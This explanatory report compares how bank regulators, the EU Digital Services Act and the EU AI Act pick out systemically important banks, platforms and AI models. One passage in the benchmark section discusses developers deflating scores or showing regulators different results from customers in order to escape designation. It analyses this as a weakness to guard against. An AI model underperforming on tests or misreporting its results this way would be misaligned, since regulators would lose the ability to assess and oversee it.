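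Studies of other banks found similar results. In 2021, Jared Berry and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compared American G-SIBs with other American banks and found that the G-SIBs contracted more at year-end and that the gap had widened since the surcharge began to apply in 2016. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, Pliszka and Schlam examined large international banks over eight years and found that G-SIBs cut certain exposures about twice as much as other banks at year-end, then expanded them about twice as much in the new year.

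None of this proves that the surcharge is the cause. Clients trade less over Christmas. Stress tests, bank levies and other capital rules also use year-end figures. G-SIBs also do more trading and face more regulation than other banks, which could explain the gap.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) is the best attempt to isolate the surcharge's effect. It uses quarterly data from 2010 to mid-2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, covering about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, and compares banks by their position relative to a bucket boundary. A bank just below a boundary has a strong reason to keep its score down, while a bank in the middle of a bucket has little to gain, and Christmas and the bank levies affect both. The first group consists of the 15 banks that had been within 40 bp below a boundary at least half the time, and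 the other 55 are the comparison group.

Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end relative to the quarters on either side. Afterwards, the comparison group's cuts stayed about the same, while the first group's grew to more than 20% in 2019. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimated that the surcharge had increased the first group's cuts by 8 percentage points. Those banks held derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion, so the extra cut is roughly €30 trillion a year. This is about 5% of the world total and half of the year-end contraction, even though derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score.

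The result holds up reasonably well. The estimate is 6 points when the sample includes only banks with more than €400 billion of assets, and 11 points above €800 billion. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in 2020 or 2021, and the equivalent result for repos is much weaker. The formula printed in the paper is also odd. It adds the drop after the third quarter to the rebound in the first, then divides by the average of those two quarters. For a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100, this gives 20%, although its business fell by 10%. A note elsewhere in the paper treats −100% as a doubling of activity, which suggests that the formula was misprinted and the calculations are right. If Naylor and colleagues used the printed formula, the true figure would be nearer €14 trillion.

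Banks just above a boundary could move into a lower bucket with a small reduction in their scores, yet they window-dress less than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest that this is because they expect supervisors to use judgment to move them straight back up. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, the power to override the score deters some gaming even when supervisors rarely use it.

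Window dressing also makes retail banks that cannot shrink in December look more important than they are, because scores are relative. In a 2023 study, Luis Garcia and colleagues recalculated the scores of EU banks using data from neighbouring quarters. According to Naylor and colleagues, Garcia's team found that up to 13 banks had faced lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of the year-end dip, and that three had avoided designation.

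### The proposal to use averages

The obvious remedy for window-dressing is to stop relying on figures from a single day. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report their indicators as averages over the year, and on the consultation page it called window-dressing "unacceptable" (Basel Committee 2024).

Some evidence already suggested that averaging works. Under the leverage ratio, a separate rule that limits a bank's total exposures relative to its capital, EU banks could use quarter-end figures, while some other countries required daily averages. In a 2022 study summarised by Naylor and colleagues, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues compared the two groups and found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks that had to average.

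The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2024), which represents large financial firms, responded that the proposed change was not "founded on robust evidence" of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, also challenged the Basel and Federal Reserve research, and objected that banks would have to measure their indicators daily instead of quarterly. The objection to daily measurement is fair, and Naylor and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent reporting is a burden. The criticism of the evidence is less convincing, because holidays and accounting rules can explain why banks shrink in December, but not why banks just below a boundary began to shrink more than the rest after the surcharge was introduced.

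The Basel Committee has been slow to act. It discussed the responses in November 2024 and announced that work would continue in 2025. According to the Basel Committee (2025), the 2025 assessment still used figures from the previous year-end, and so did the 2026 list.

Banks cannot manipulate the payments and underwriting indicators this way, because these are totals for the whole year and a quiet last week of December hardly changes them. A regulator scoring AI agents could likewise use yearly transaction totals instead of counting agents on a known day. A company could switch off many of its agents for that day far more cheaply than a bank can unwind its derivatives, but the transactions they had already made that year would still count.

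### Official weights and effective weights

Sylvain Benoit, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon, three finance professors in France, raised a more basic objection in a letter to the Basel Committee (2017), which would apply even if every bank reported honestly. They pointed out that although the five categories officially count equally, those in which banks differ most have the most influence on the ranking, because the formula adds the categories up without first putting them on a common scale.

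A simplified score with two equally weighted categories shows why. Suppose that size scores typically vary by about 100 bp from bank to bank, and substitutability scores by about 300 bp. (These are standard deviations, the usual measure of spread.)

| | Size | Substitutability | Simple average | Average after dividing by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank P | 400 | 100 | 250 | 2.17 |
| Bank Q | 100 | 700 | 400 | 1.67 |

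Bank Q is well ahead on the simple average because of its 600 bp lead in substitutability. But that lead is only two standard deviations in that category, while Bank P's 300 bp lead in size is three. Dividing each score by its category's standard deviation puts Bank P first.

Benoit and colleagues propose dividing each category by its standard deviation across banks and then averaging the results. They would also abolish the cap on substitutability, because it gives the largest custodians no incentive to shrink. But they warn against removing the cap without the rescaling, because substitutability would then dominate the score. Some custodians might then close part of their repo business to lower their total scores, which would concentrate the repo market in fewer firms.

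In *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016) used data on 106 banks to calculate that the distortion lowered some banks' required capital by more than €20 billion, or 16% of their Tier 1 capital, which is mostly common equity. American global banks and custodians benefited most. The published article, *Pitfalls in systemic-risk scoring* (Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2019), extended the analysis to 119 banks and again found a severe distortion.

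The statistical point is correct, but the remedy is questionable. Like the cap, standardising would make the real concentration of custody in a few banks count for less in the scores. Benoit and colleagues also assume that equal weights should give each category equal influence on the ranking. The Committee could reply that equal weights mean 1% of the world's custody business matters as much as 1% of its lending, though its own cap weakens that reply because it is meant to limit one category's influence. Standardising would also make scores harder to predict, because each bank's score would depend on the spread among all the other banks as well as on their totals. Its advantage over the cap is that a dominant custodian could still lower its score by shrinking.

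A composite score for AI agents would probably need a similar decision early on. If a few companies handled nearly all the payments made by agents while use was spread across many companies, payments would largely determine the ranking, whatever the official weights were.

Exchange rates also distort scores. Because the Committee works in euros, a currency's fall against the euro lowers the scores of banks that report in it. A falling currency often accompanies a worsening economy, so scores can fall when a country's banks are more likely to get into trouble. Benoit and colleagues separated changes in scores into the effects of a bank's own business, other banks' business and currencies, and found that the currency effect was large. JPMorgan significantly reduced its indicators in dollars between 2014 and 2015, but the dollar's rise cancelled out the reduction. Benoit and colleagues propose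 using fixed reference rates that are updated occasionally.

### Have designated banks become smaller or safer?

Supporters of the regime can show that G-SIBs have changed in the intended direction. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the regime's first ten years and found that the average G-SIB score had fallen since 2013, mainly because of lower scores for complexity and interconnectedness. The average score of other banks in the sample had risen. But G-SIBs had increased their share of payments and cross-border business. An earlier study by Carvalho and colleagues, covering 104 banks from 2013 to 2017, also found that most G-SIBs had reduced their scores.

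This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score is relative, so when G-SIBs' scores fall, other banks' scores rise almost automatically, and the two trends are largely one finding. The scores also come from year-end data, so some of the decline could be window dressing. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because in quarterly estimates by Behn and colleagues, the scores of euro area G-SIBs drifted down over several years as well as dipping each December. But the euro fell sharply against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, which would have lowered these banks' scores without any change in their business.

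On safety, Libertucci and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Goel and colleagues of about 500 large banks from 2005 to 2018. Goel and colleagues estimated that the probability of default had fallen since the financial crisis, and further at G-SIBs than elsewhere, mainly because their capital ratios had improved and they had become less exposed to a sudden loss of funding. G-SIBs had also slowed their growth more than other banks. The higher capital is partly compliance with the surcharge, as the Committee intended. It is harder to say how much of the improvement the surcharge caused, because Goel and colleagues found that some of these changes had begun soon after the crisis and that the regime strengthened them.

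A second study by Goel and colleagues (2021) deals with two of the measurement problems by holding sample totals and exchange rates fixed. It found that the less profitable G-SIBs did shrink their systemic footprint compared with equally unprofitable banks outside the regime. The more profitable G-SIBs did not, presumably because they could afford the surcharge. Goel and colleagues concluded that raising the surcharge might make the less profitable G-SIBs shrink faster and shift more of the world's banking to their more profitable rivals, which could increase systemic risk.

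## How does the Digital Services Act decide that a service is very large?

The European Commission designates an online platform or search engine as very large under the Digital Services Act once it averages at least 45 million monthly active recipients (roughly, users) in the EU. Designation does not depend on how dangerous the service is, so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that its service is safe. The difficult questions have been which services the law covers and which of their visitors count as recipients.

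### From a published number to binding duties

The rule is in Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full. The threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, which was about 447 million in 2020. If the population changes by at least 5% from that level, or about 22 million people, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new figure, rounded to the nearest million. So far the population has changed much less.

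The threshold is an absolute number, so more services cross it when the whole industry grows, whereas a Basel score compares banks only with each other.

At least every six months, all providers except small firms must publish their average number of monthly users over the previous six months. Suppose a video service has 40, 42, 44, 46, 50 and 54 million users in successive months. Its average is 46 million, so it qualifies as very large even though it was below the 45 million threshold for half the period. Averaging also makes it harder for platforms than for banks to lower their figures temporarily for a reporting date.

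Before designating a service as very large, the Commission must consult the country where the provider is established or consider information from that country's regulator. It can rely on the provider's published user figure, ask for more information, or use any other information it has, so a provider gains little by publishing nothing. If the Commission uses evidence other than the published figure, the provider has ten working days to respond.

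Article 33 has no equivalent of supervisory judgment. The Commission must designate a service above the threshold and cannot designate one below it, however worrying that service is. The Commission has some control over timing because the Article sets no deadline for the decision.

The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The Commission ends a designation only after the service has spent an uninterrupted year below the threshold of 45 million users, and the duties then continue for another four months. A service that falls below the threshold therefore keeps its extra duties for at least 16 more months, which stops services near the threshold from moving in and out of the top tier with every new count. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a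 pornographic webcam site, on 27 May 2025, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later.

Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists other duties besides risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. The provider of a very large service must mitigate the risks, pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish an archive of its advertisements and set up a compliance department. The Commission can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

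These duties involve different work for different services. A marketplace has to look for unsafe toys, for example, and a social network for election falsehoods. Enforcement can be slow. The Commission designated Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, on 31 May 2024, and on 28 May 2026 fined it €200 million for inadequately assessing the risk of illegal products.

### Counting active recipients

An active recipient of a platform is anyone who posts something on it or sees information that it hosts for others. For a search engine, it is anyone who enters a query and sees results. Nobody needs an account to count, and under Recital 77 of the Act, people can count without clicking, commenting or buying anything. The recital also allows providers to leave out bots and other automated visitors if they can do so without further tracking.

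Article 33 lets the Commission prescribe a counting method, but the Commission has not done so. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, points out that providers therefore count in different ways, so their figures are not necessarily comparable. The Commission publishes the figures with a warning that the providers supplied them and that it may still assess the providers' methods.

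The lack of a method for counting users has already led to legal challenges over the supervisory fee, which also depends on user numbers. TikTok and Meta challenged their fees for 2023, and the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission has appealed.

### Zalando and the shoppers it could not separate

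The first court ruling on the user count concerned Zalando, a German online fashion shop. The Commission designated it as very large on 25 April 2023, among the first 19 services, because more than 83 million people in the EU used its site in an average month.

Zalando sells clothes and beauty products on its website, and through its Partner Programme it lets other companies sell there too. Under the Act, an online platform stores and spreads information that other people supply. When Zalando sells its own stock, it supplies the product information itself, and both sides agreed that this part of the business was not an online platform.

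Zalando argued that only people who saw its partners' listings should count. It had no direct record of these people, so it used the partners' share of the value of sales to estimate that there were about 30 million, well below the threshold. Zalando also argued that the Act did not cover the Partner Programme, because Zalando edits its partners' pictures and descriptions before publishing them.

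The General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) summarises its reasoning. Zalando's editing made no difference, because the information still came at least partly from the partners. The court rejected the estimate because sales are a poor measure of what people see. A visitor can look at a partner's coat and then buy nothing, or buy one from Zalando.

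The website's design made the groups even harder to separate. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site sometimes used a single page with one set of text and images. Shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. Since Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information, the court allowed the Commission to treat all 83 million as having seen it. Zalando could have reported a lower figure if it had been able to calculate one reliably.

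The result is probably right on the facts as well. Zalando passes the threshold if 54% of its visitors see even one partner listing in a month. Suppose partners supply 36% of the listings people look at, as Zalando's own estimate implies. If each view were independent, 59% of people who looked at two products would see at least one from a partner (1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59). That would be about 49 million people if every visitor looked at two products. Views are not independent, because some shoppers keep returning to the same brand, but many people look at far more than two products.

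Zalando had a fairer complaint about unequal treatment. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, said that the Commission had designated Zalando "on the basis of visitors" and other companies "on the basis of users", as Pinsent Masons reported. The court answered that if other providers count too narrowly, they are breaching the Act, and their breach does not make the Act itself defective. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it doesn't help a company whose competitors are undercounting. The court also held that the law was clear enough without an official counting method. Providers have to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate their users.

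The ruling affects any service that mixes its own material with other people's. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, gives the example of streaming services that offer licensed music alongside users' uploads. The ruling also gives a company just above the threshold an awkward incentive to record more about what each visitor sees, because a provider that can tell which visitors saw other people's material may report only that lower number.

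Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The appeal, which Peers lists as pending, can concern only points of law. The judges will therefore not recount Zalando's visitors, but they could decide that the Commission has to prove which visitors saw which content. That would make mixed services much harder to designate.

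### Amazon's attack on the threshold itself

Amazon challenged the rule itself rather than the user count, arguing that the special regime for very large platforms breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and the right to equal treatment. According to Peers, Amazon also argued that online shops do not create systemic risks and that the EU could have achieved its aims by less burdensome means.

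The General Court dismissed Amazon's case on 19 November 2025. According to *DSA* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the judges accepted that the duties could be expensive and could force Amazon to change how it works. They found this burden justified because a marketplace with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal content. They therefore held that a distinction based on user numbers was "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate".

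EU legislators have broad discretion, so the court applied a lenient test and asked only whether they had made a manifest error. Its ruling means that a user count is a lawful way to choose platforms, but the court did not find that it is the best way.

Amazon has appealed the ruling, and so has the Commission, although it won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the court should not have let Amazon contest some of the Act's provisions in this case.

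On 14 October 2026 the General Court also upheld the designation of Stripchat, although the Commission had ended that designation more than a year earlier (Baldari, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, 2026). InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard among the issues in the case.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

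In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, clearly enough for designation, and Euronews (2025) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that an assessment had begun. The Commission designated the service ten months later, on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI's reported figure was 159.1 million.

The delay probably had more to do with ChatGPT's legal category than with its user numbers. Article 33 covers only online platforms and search engines, and a chatbot is not obviously either. A platform spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation does not do. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine used this definition in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, to argue that it could qualify as a search engine (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and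 the EU*, 2026). OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT.

The Commission's press release, reprinted in EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, likewise treats ChatGPT as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, including by searching the web. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is. Grok is built into X, which the Commission had already designated, so in January 2026 the Commission could open an investigation into Grok without counting the chatbot's users.

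The 159.1 million figure covers ChatGPT's search function, averaged over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026). It excludes people who chat without searching the web. The Commission has not designated the chat function separately, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question whether it will. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it with Snapchat's designation, which covers the social network but not messaging. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people used Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

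The chat function may still come under the risk assessment. Article 34 requires providers to assess risks from a service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as one. The Commission's press release also mentions its power to investigate related systems. If chat is included, OpenAI would have to examine how the chatbot affects elections or users' mental health even when it does not search the web. On a narrower reading that covers only search, OpenAI would have to separate the answers in a single conversation that used web search from those that did not. The wider reading seems more workable, but no court has ruled on it.

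OpenAI must comply with the duties from the turn of the year, with the exact day depending on when the European Commission notified it. Under Article 33(6), the duties apply from four months after notification, and four months from 31 August is 31 December. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* also gives the services four months, "i.e. by January 2027". Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and Creatives Unite both gave the end of November 2026, which is only three months after 31 August, although both also mention a four-month period.

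By then, about 14 months will have passed since OpenAI published a figure far above the threshold. That is quicker than the two years it takes in banking, but still a long time for a chatbot. In *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, Slaughter and May expects risk assessment to be harder for AI services because their models and features change quickly.

### Advantages and costs of a single number

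To designate a service as very large, the Commission has to establish only that it belongs to a legal category and has at least 45 million users. Unlike the American regulators in the MetLife case, the Commission doesn't have to predict a disaster. So far it has won against Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat.

Companies and outside observers can also see designation coming. Outsiders can't easily check a provider's user count, however, because only the provider has the underlying records. An error in the count would seldom change the result for the largest services. ChatGPT would qualify even if OpenAI had overstated its search users by a factor of three. Errors matter more near the threshold of 45 million users. Roblox, with 46.6 million, would fall below it if another method gave a count 4% lower, and the pornography site XNXX is on the list at exactly 45 million.

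The indicator suits many of the harms the Act addresses. If the danger is that people will see illegal or harmful material, the number who might see it is a sensible measure of the possible damage. The General Court relied on this reasoning in both the Zalando and Amazon cases.

But the count doesn't reflect what people do on a service. Someone who looks up one fact on Wikipedia in a month counts as much as a teenager who spends five hours a day on TikTok. A forum with two million users that encouraged self-harm would stay out of the top tier, although national regulators could still enforce the Act's general rules against it. The defence of the simple rule is that the risk assessment accounts for these differences after designation. This works for a harmless service above the threshold, which can report that it has few risks to manage, but a dangerous service below the threshold doesn't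 have to do the assessment.

The simple number has also shifted disputes to the definition of what it counts, instead of ending them. Zalando accepted that 83 million people used its website but disputed how many of them the law counted. ChatGPT's user number was public long before the Commission settled what kind of service ChatGPT was. These disputes are narrower than the one over MetLife, and an official method could resolve some of them.

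### An agent with few users and wide powers

A user count suits AI agents less well than it suits social networks, where the users are the main people at risk, because an agent can harm people who never use it. When an agent chooses suppliers, pays invoices or rejects job applicants, the people affected may not know that it exists.

Suppose 4,000 wholesalers in the EU use the same purchasing agent, and each lets it spend up to €500,000 a month without approval. If five employees at each firm work with the agent, it has 20,000 users, or 0.04% of the threshold. It can spend up to €2 billion a month across all the firms. If a faulty update made it reject every supplier below a certain size, thousands of small manufacturers could lose their orders within days, but none of them would be counted as users.

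Lowering the threshold would not solve this. To include the purchasing agent, legislators would have to set it at 20,000 users, which would also cover many hobby forums and local marketplaces. Reach can still be useful as one criterion among several, as it is in the EU AI Act.

Even with 45 million users, the purchasing agent would probably fall outside Article 33. It does not publish other people's content, so it is not an online platform. ChatGPT qualified because people can ask it to search the web. The purchasing agent may also search the web for suppliers, but its customers use it to order and pay for goods, and they may never see any search results.

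The outcome also depends on whether the agent is part of a larger service. If a designated marketplace built the same purchasing agent into its website, the marketplace's existing duty to assess its service's risks would cover the agent. If the agent was likely to have a critical impact on those risks, the marketplace would have to assess it before launch, even if only 20,000 people would use it. A start-up selling the same agent separately would have none of these duties.

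Agents could distort the counts of ordinary platforms too. Providers may leave out automated visitors, and the Act does not specify how to treat a bot that is shopping for a particular person. If enough people sent agents to browse for them, a marketplace could keep all its sales while its count of active recipients fell. If the count stayed below 45 million for a year, the Commission would have to end the marketplace's designation.

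## How does the EU AI Act single out models with systemic risk?

The EU AI Act uses both a numerical threshold and official judgment to single out models with systemic risk. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has high-impact capabilities, which it presumes once the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII, though it does not appear to have done so yet. Designation suits AI agents better than the compute threshold does, because the criteria include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

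### Two routes into the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

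A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet point (a). A model below that threshold could still qualify if tests showed that it matched the most advanced models, but Article 51 doesn't specify which tests to use or what scores are needed, so in practice the compute threshold is the only clear criterion.

The routes also differ in who has to act first. A model that meets point (a) is in the class automatically, and its provider has to report it, whereas point (b) has no effect until the Commission makes a decision. The Digital Services Act has no automatic route, so even a platform with 400 million users has no extra duties until the Commission designates it.

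Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can do so by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation amending the Act itself, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 flags the passages that the Omnibus changed. None are in Articles 51 and 52, and the threshold is still 10^25.

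### How to count training compute

In 2024 and 2025, fifteen outside experts advised the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, on how to apply these rules. The Commission released their six studies on 14 October 2025. The studies give the experts' own opinions, which the Commission has not adopted.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate compute. The first uses the design of the model:

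training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the threshold, and using 17 trillion tokens would put it above.

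The second estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed they achieve, which is usually 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold in about 18 days.

Adding up the computation used to train a model is easy compared with deciding what to include. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reprints Recital 111 of the Act, which covers all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another AI model). Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly changes the parameters of the final model. Their rule leaves out failed experiments. It also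 leaves out most synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the recital includes synthetic data, so a provider that followed their rule could undercount.

Another difficulty is that a developer can join several trained models into one "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each token. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the training compute of the largest component, not the sum, on the grounds that combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this. Ten components trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, nine times the threshold, but the combined model would still count as below it.

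### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

The compute threshold's most distinctive advantage is early warning. A bank's Basel score and a platform's user count measure past business and existing users, whereas a developer plans a large training run in advance because it has to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers first notify the Commission when they reserve them, typically three to four weeks before training starts. Since training a leading model usually takes two to four months, officials would know about the model long before anyone could use it. They would not yet know what it could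 do, so Erben and colleagues propose further reports after training and again when the model is final.

Compute is also easy to measure, because the developer already has the figures and no one has to test the model. The threshold spares small firms too, because training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

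Outsiders can check compute more easily than most facts about an AI model, but at present they rely heavily on figures from the provider. Regulators can ask for both estimates and look for discrepancies, or investigate a model that performs suspiciously well for its reported compute. Cloud companies could often confirm how many chips a customer used, but Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Act lets officials demand this. They also doubt that anyone could detect every undeclared training run without new laws or international agreements.

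### The case against compute

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in which models regulators single out, but independent critics have made similar points. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the compute threshold may be an unreliable guide to risk and may favour particular technologies and business models.

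The technical evidence partly supports them. Erben and colleagues, who defend the threshold, report that compute predicts very well how accurately a model guesses the next word. It predicts average performance across many tasks less well, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness because many of the dangers that worry regulators come from single tasks, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a pathogen.

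The link has also weakened as training methods have changed. Developers now get large improvements from a second stage of training that uses comparatively little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage to improve the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer each time someone uses them, which adds nothing to their training compute.

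The training-compute threshold leaves out what happens to a model after training, which is its most important omission for agents. A model can do far more damage once a company gives it a web browser, a long-term memory and access to a bank account, but its training compute stays the same. The Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

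These objections would matter less if officials used compute only to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler defend it mainly as a filter of this kind. Under the AI Act, however, the provider of a model above the threshold takes on the full duties of the class unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Missing a dangerous model may be a worse error than including a harmless one. The presumption does not cover a model that uses little compute but has dangerous abilities, so officials have to find it in some other way.

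### Where to put the threshold

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would offset only about 18 months of growth. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at one tenth of that run's compute.

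Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Each year a developer needs less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. A regulator that wants to catch every model able to do a particular dangerous thing has to keep lowering the threshold, while one that wants to track only the leading models has to keep raising it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to "the most advanced" models, which favours raising it, but many people who worry about AI risk probably care more about the fixed level of danger.

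### Measuring capability directly

Regulators could test capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy for it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed a composite score for this purpose in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They start with results for more than 30 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

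They put the four sets of results on a common scale by dividing each by its spread, as Benoit and colleagues recommended for the Basel score. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. With results written as fractions, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

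A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example reference model. A hypothetical model with results of 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% would score 1.37 and qualify.

Few providers would need to run every test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a provider could stop testing if its model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and that the expensive tests should come last. They would update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. These updates are essential because developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4o, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was too easy to distinguish between the leading models.

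The elaborate statistics may be unnecessary. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tried a simpler version, the four benchmarks received almost equal weights, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking and be much easier to explain in court. The choice of reference model matters more than the weights, and it is a policy decision.

Cheating is a bigger problem with benchmarks than with compute. If the hypothetical model's developer made it score 38% on GPQA-diamond instead of 50%, its total would fall to 0.97 and it would escape designation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same benchmarks. They would also let the regulator's score override the developer's when the regulator gets a higher one with the same method. Reputation would not deter a developer that gave customers one set of results and officials another, so preventing cheating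 would depend mostly on the regulator's own tests.

The formula in the worked example also omits agentic benchmarks, although Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding two, one on fixing real software and one on machine-learning engineering. These two are the most expensive to run, and developers could more easily understate their results, which depend on the tools the tester gives the model.

### Advanced models are not necessarily dangerous ones

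Even if the capability test measured capability perfectly, it would still rank models against each other, and a model's rank does not show whether it is dangerous. If every developer made its models safe, the most advanced would still carry the heaviest duties, while models slightly behind the leaders would escape the test even if all models became dangerous.

The Basel score is also relative, but a bank's share of the world's payments is itself a reason its failure would hurt others. A model's lead on a mathematics test is not directly connected to harm in this way.

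The best reply is that new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models. The Commission argues that such models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art. Studying them also shows regulators what ordinary models may be able to do a year or two later. These are good reasons to study the most advanced models, but they do not justify ignoring a danger once it has spread to cheaper ones.

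Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual trigger" in which regulators would combine capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. A model with mediocre general ability might still help someone plan a cyberattack, and a general test would not reveal this.

Because safety tests are expensive, Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would undergo cheap capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that crossed a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would undergo detailed tests for specific dangers, such as biological weapons.

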